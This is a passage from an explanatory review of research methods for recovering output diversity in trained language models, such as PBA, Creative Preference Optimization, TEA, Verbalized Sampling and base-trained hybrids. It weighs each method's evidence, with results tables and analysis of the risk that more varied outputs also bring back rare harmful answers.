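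The molecule results give more information about the top of the quality range. A program scored each molecule from 0 to 1 for predicted binding strength and ease of synthesis, and the researchers counted the different molecules that scored above a threshold within a fixed number of evaluations. In one task, inverse scaling raised the count above 0.80 from 5,695 to 7,371 (29%) and the count above 0.85 from 418 to 1,580 (nearly fourfold). In a harder task, the standard method produced one molecule above 0.80 and inverse scaling produced 1,478.

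The method therefore helped most where the standard was highest, at least according to the program, since nobody made the molecules to test them. The counts also cover everything found during the search, while the model was still learning, so they don't describe the output distribution of a finished model.

The method would be hard to extend to prose because it needs a rule for when two outputs are the same. If all 16 stories in a group differ in wording, each occurs once and every reward is multiplied by 16, so their relative rewards don't change. Someone would first have to group the stories by plot or idea, and the method would then preserve only the differences between those groups.

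Making each answer's probability proportional to its reward would also be dangerous if harmful answers received any reward. If the only possible answers were an ordinary one with a reward of 1, a brilliant one with 0.5 and a harmful one with 0.05, the harmful answer would appear about 3% of the time. Sinha and colleagues warn that extra diversity can preserve undesirable outputs that the reward doesn't penalise enough, and they recommend toxicity filters for molecules. Their experiments did not measure harm.

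In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. (2026) replace the usual KL penalty with other divergences that penalize the model for dropping answers its starting version gave. They repeatedly use samples from the starting model during training, an approach they compare to rehearsal. They report higher pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics and database queries, and less forgetting of other skills.

In GX-Chen and colleagues' theory, reversing the KL penalty doesn't by itself guarantee a varied optimum. Rehearsal may still help in practice by repeatedly showing the model correct answers that its own samples no longer include. But it can't show the model an answer too rare to appear in the stored samples, and it would also repeat any harmful answers stored there unless developers removed them first.

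### Leaving the hardest problems alone

Zhou attributes lost solutions to training groups that contain no correct answer, and proposes treating such problems differently. Per-Problem Base Anchoring (PBA) first draws eight answers to each problem from the base model. If at least one is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO training. If none is, training only penalises the model for moving away from the base model on that problem. About 70% of the problems had no correct answer among the eight. The extra samples amount to about 1% of the number that GRPO draws anyway.

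The table shows results on the competition problems that Zhou kept out of training. The figures for GRPO and PBA are averages of three runs, and those for the other three trained versions come from one run each.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO, stopped early | 25.0 | 70.2 |
| GRPO with a reward for entropy | 22.9 | 70.8 |
| GRPO without the hard problems | 26.7 | 70.5 |
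| PBA | 29.0 | 73.0 |

PBA did best in both columns, so there was no trade-off between average accuracy and coverage in these figures. The simpler alternatives also beat GRPO at 256 attempts. Stopping early barely lowered single-attempt accuracy, and any developer who saves checkpoints during training can do it.

The PBA figures need independent confirmation because Zhou's counts of lost problems contradict each other, as they did for GRPO. Zhou reports that PBA lost 91 problems at the edge of the base model's reach but only 73 problems in total.

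Zhou writes that PBA is not a general safety method, and applying its rule to harmful requests would be a mistake. If a base model almost never gives a safe answer to some request, eight samples will probably contain none. PBA would then hold the model close to its original behaviour on the requests where it most needs to change.

### Preference data that reward creativity

Another approach changes which preferences the model learns from. Diverse Preference Optimization, by Lanchantin and colleagues, uses a measure of diversity to select the training pairs. Chung and colleagues keep the pairs but give more weight to those in which the preferred answer differs from other preferred answers to the same prompt. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extend this weighting to four qualities. They multiply the DPO loss for each pair by

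$$\lambda_d\, d + \lambda_n\, n + \lambda_s\, s + \lambda_q\, g$$

where $d$, $n$, $s$ and $g$ are the preferred answer's scores for diversity, novelty, surprise and quality, and each $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer chooses. Surprise is the answer's improbability under another language model, and a reward model supplies the quality score.

The weighting makes creative winners count for more, but it doesn't help an original answer that raters rejected, because that answer still loses its pair. The choice of raters therefore matters at least as much as the formula. Ismayilzada and colleagues built 42,058 training pairs from answers that people had written for psychological tests of creativity, using human ratings of how creative the answers were. Training on these pairs with standard DPO already produced more novel, diverse and surprising answers than GPT-4o and other commercial models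 gave. This fits the earlier evidence that reward models judge writing better when they learn from better judgements.

Adding the creativity weights improved these scores further, with little loss of quality. But training and testing used the same formulas for novelty, diversity and surprise, so a model could do well by learning what the formulas reward. Adding the quality score to the weighting raised quality but lowered the other scores. On NoveltyBench, a separate benchmark, the researchers' models were more novel than the SFT-only version, which had the highest quality.

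People also compared the models' answers without knowing that AI had written them. The version weighted for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four models it was compared with, including GPT-4o. This is better evidence because human judges assessed creativity as a whole. But the test was small, with 320 comparisons spread over 20 pairs of models and only four prompts, all asking people or models to complete a sentence. The comparisons measured how creative typical answers were, so they don't show whether the best answer in a large sample improved.

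### Training for the best of many answers

If a user will draw many answers and keep the best, a developer can train the model directly to improve that best answer. Some methods reward a group of answers when at least one is correct (a pass@k objective), and others reward the group's highest score (max@k). These methods usually need as many samples per prompt during training as the user will draw later. *What should post-training optimize?* reduces that number with tail-extrapolated advantage (TEA), which uses the best-of-$N$ tail formula to estimate from 64 answers how training should change the model to improve the best of 128.

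TEA takes the top quarter of the 64 answers, with lowest score $t$, mean $\mu_{\text{top}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{top}}$. An answer in that quarter with score $s$ gets the weight

$$(s - t) + \frac{\kappa}{2\sigma_{\text{top}}}\left[(s-\mu_{\text{top}})^2 - (t-\mu_{\text{top}})^2\right]$$

where $\kappa$ is the constant in front of $\sigma_{\text{top}}$ in the tail formula, about 2.7 here. Negative weights become zero, and all other answers also get zero. Finally, TEA subtracts the group's average weight from every answer's weight, so answers above the average become more likely and the rest less likely.

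If the scores follow a standard bell curve, only the roughly four of the 64 answers that score above about 1.5 get a positive weight. An answer scoring 2.5 gets nearly three times the weight of one scoring 2.

The main experiment trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and drew 256 answers to each of 250 new prompts. The table gives the average reward-model score of the best answer.

| | Best of 1 | Best of 8 | Best of 128 |
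|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.13 | 6.73 | 12.15 |
| Best earlier best-of-N method at 128 | −1.45 | 6.87 | 12.51 |
| GRPO with normalised rewards | 0.45 | 7.69 | 13.12 |
| TEA | 0.58 | 8.24 | 13.72 |

The earlier best-of-N method made the single answer worse and the best of 128 slightly better, as expected. TEA improved both, beating GRPO by 1.7 points for a single answer and 1.6 for the best of 128, so in this model it mostly raised scores across the whole range rather than specifically at the top. With a different model, Qwen3-4B, TEA's lead grew from 0.8 points for a single answer to 3.5 for the best of 128, which is much better evidence of a stronger upper tail.

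A standard variant of GRPO that normalises the rewards produced about 60% of TEA's gain at 128 answers. A separate language model chose TEA's selected answers over this variant's on 136 of 250 prompts. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. TEA's advantage over plain GRPO, the 61% reported earlier, is clearer. The scores in the table come from a reward model, and the comparison doesn't include the model before training.

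This kind of training also has a safety weakness. TEA gives zero weight to every answer outside the top quarter, so it pushes a dull answer down as hard as a dangerous one. Plain GRPO pushes an answer down harder the lower it scores. Ignoring how bad the bad answers are makes sense if someone will discard them, but not if the same model also answers ordinary users one reply at a time. The separate judge compared only the selected answers, with safety as one of several criteria, so its comparison can't reveal harm among the other 127.

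### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling as a remedy for typicality bias. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. They reason that a model with collapsed outputs still gives its most typical reply to each kind of request. The typical reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one stock joke, while the typical reply to a request for a distribution is a spread of jokes, which may resemble the variety in the pretraining data.

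In one test of this, a model was asked repeatedly to name an American state and kept answering California or Texas. When it instead listed states with probabilities, those probabilities, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often the states appear in a large pretraining dataset. This is an easy case, because there are only 50 answers and the model can name all of them.

For poems, stories and jokes, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, and raised human evaluation scores by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more. Users can also ask for answers with a probability below some limit, such as 10%, and lower limits produced more variety.

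These results are good evidence that models can still produce much of the lost variety when asked. They are weaker evidence about the valuable tail, because a model can list five different jokes without any of them being excellent. The stated probabilities are text the model writes, not its actual output probabilities, so an answer labelled "1%" may be one it gives often. Asking for too many answers at once lowers their quality, so users who want hundreds of ideas have to make many separate requests, and the lists may start to repeat one another.

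Zhang and colleagues ran a separate safety evaluation and concluded that the method doesn't make models less safe. Few of the other methods had any such test. But ruling out an increase in rare harm would require sampling thousands of responses to each harmful request, ideally with the version of the prompt that asks for improbable answers.

### Combining the base and trained models

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues tested a hybrid that takes a few tokens from the trained model. The hybrid kept more coverage than the trained model at both Qwen3 sizes they tried. The table gives the percentage of 120 AIME problems solved.

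| | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 10.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| 4B, trained | 19.8 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| 4B, hybrid | 19.0 | 61.0 | 67.5 |
| 8B, base | 19.8 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| 8B, trained | 28.3 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| 8B, hybrid | 27.2 | 64.2 | 72.5 |

With 256 attempts, both hybrids solved more problems than either of their parent models, and each was only about one point less accurate than its trained parent on a single attempt. The original coverage therefore probably survived, which few experiments can test because few include the model before training. The smaller hybrid's lead over its base model was 5.9 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7, so the true difference could be zero.

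The table compares equal numbers of attempts, but each hybrid attempt takes more computing. If it takes twice as much, a fairer comparison is between 128 hybrid attempts and 256 attempts by the trained model. The smaller hybrid then solves 61.0%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, and the larger one solves 64.2%, compared with 66.8%. The gain in coverage disappears, although the method could still be worthwhile if checking answers takes more resources than generating them.

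Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing a model at random for each whole answer. When 92% of answers came from the smaller trained model, the mixture matched the hybrid's single-attempt accuracy but solved only 61.5% of the problems in 256 attempts. Changing the trained model's temperature to 0.4 or 0.8 did not improve its coverage. Someone who cares only about coverage could split the attempts evenly between the two models, which would cover problems that either can solve. This would be a useful comparison because it needs no new method and takes no more compute than sampling from one model.

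*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Chenghao Yang, 2026) applies a similar idea to open-ended writing. A system called BACO chooses between a base model and its aligned version for each token, and a threshold controls how much the base model contributes. On the prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, BACO's outputs were less repetitive than those of single models. BACO also achieved better combinations of diversity and quality, as scored by a reward model, than a single model did when its settings were changed.

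The hybrid experiments by Zhang and colleagues cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether a hybrid would still refuse harmful requests. If the trained model starts to refuse and the base model doesn't, the hybrid uses the trained model's token. But wherever their top choices agree, the hybrid samples from the base model, which may give more probability to a harmful continuation. A developer would need to test this before releasing such a system publicly.

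### What the harm tests covered

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a 2026 paper on output diversity, describes a direct conflict between safety, which calls for uniform outputs, and creative work, which benefits from varied ones. It also cites evidence that reward models trained for safety give lower scores to African American English, so uniformity can suppress harmless variation too. Developers could try to avoid the conflict by encouraging variety only on prompts where it is safe. That would work for jokes about coffee but not for biology questions, because an unusual answer there might describe a new treatment or a new danger.

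Creative Preference Optimization provides the clearest sign that the valuable and harmful tails return together. Ismayilzada and colleagues informally observed, without measuring a rate, that their models gave more unsafe or toxic answers, even to prompts that didn't ask for any. They advise against using the models where safety is critical and favour releasing them only under a licence. Their dataset also includes answers to tests of malevolent creativity, which ask people for inventive ways to do harm, so the models may have learned the behaviour from those answers rather than from the push for novelty. Retraining without those answers would help separate the two explanations.

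By contrast, the method in *EvoPref* (2026), which has the most explicit safety result, scored higher on both diversity and safety than ORPO, another preference-training method. It evolves a population of adapters, small sets of weights added to a model, and keeps several that balance helpfulness, safety and other goals differently. On 500 real user queries, it scored 79.8% for diversity, against 67.1% for ORPO. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, 91.2% of its answers were safe, against 86.4% for ORPO.

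The safety figure, however, describes a single adapter that the researchers chose for its safety. It shows that a varied population can contain a safer model than standard training produces, which is useful to a developer who will release only one, but it doesn't show that the population's varied answers are safe. If users received answers from every adapter, the harm rate would be the average over all of them, including those that are less safe but more helpful.

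Even a test of the varied outputs themselves could miss a large rise in rare harm if it collected only a few hundred answers.
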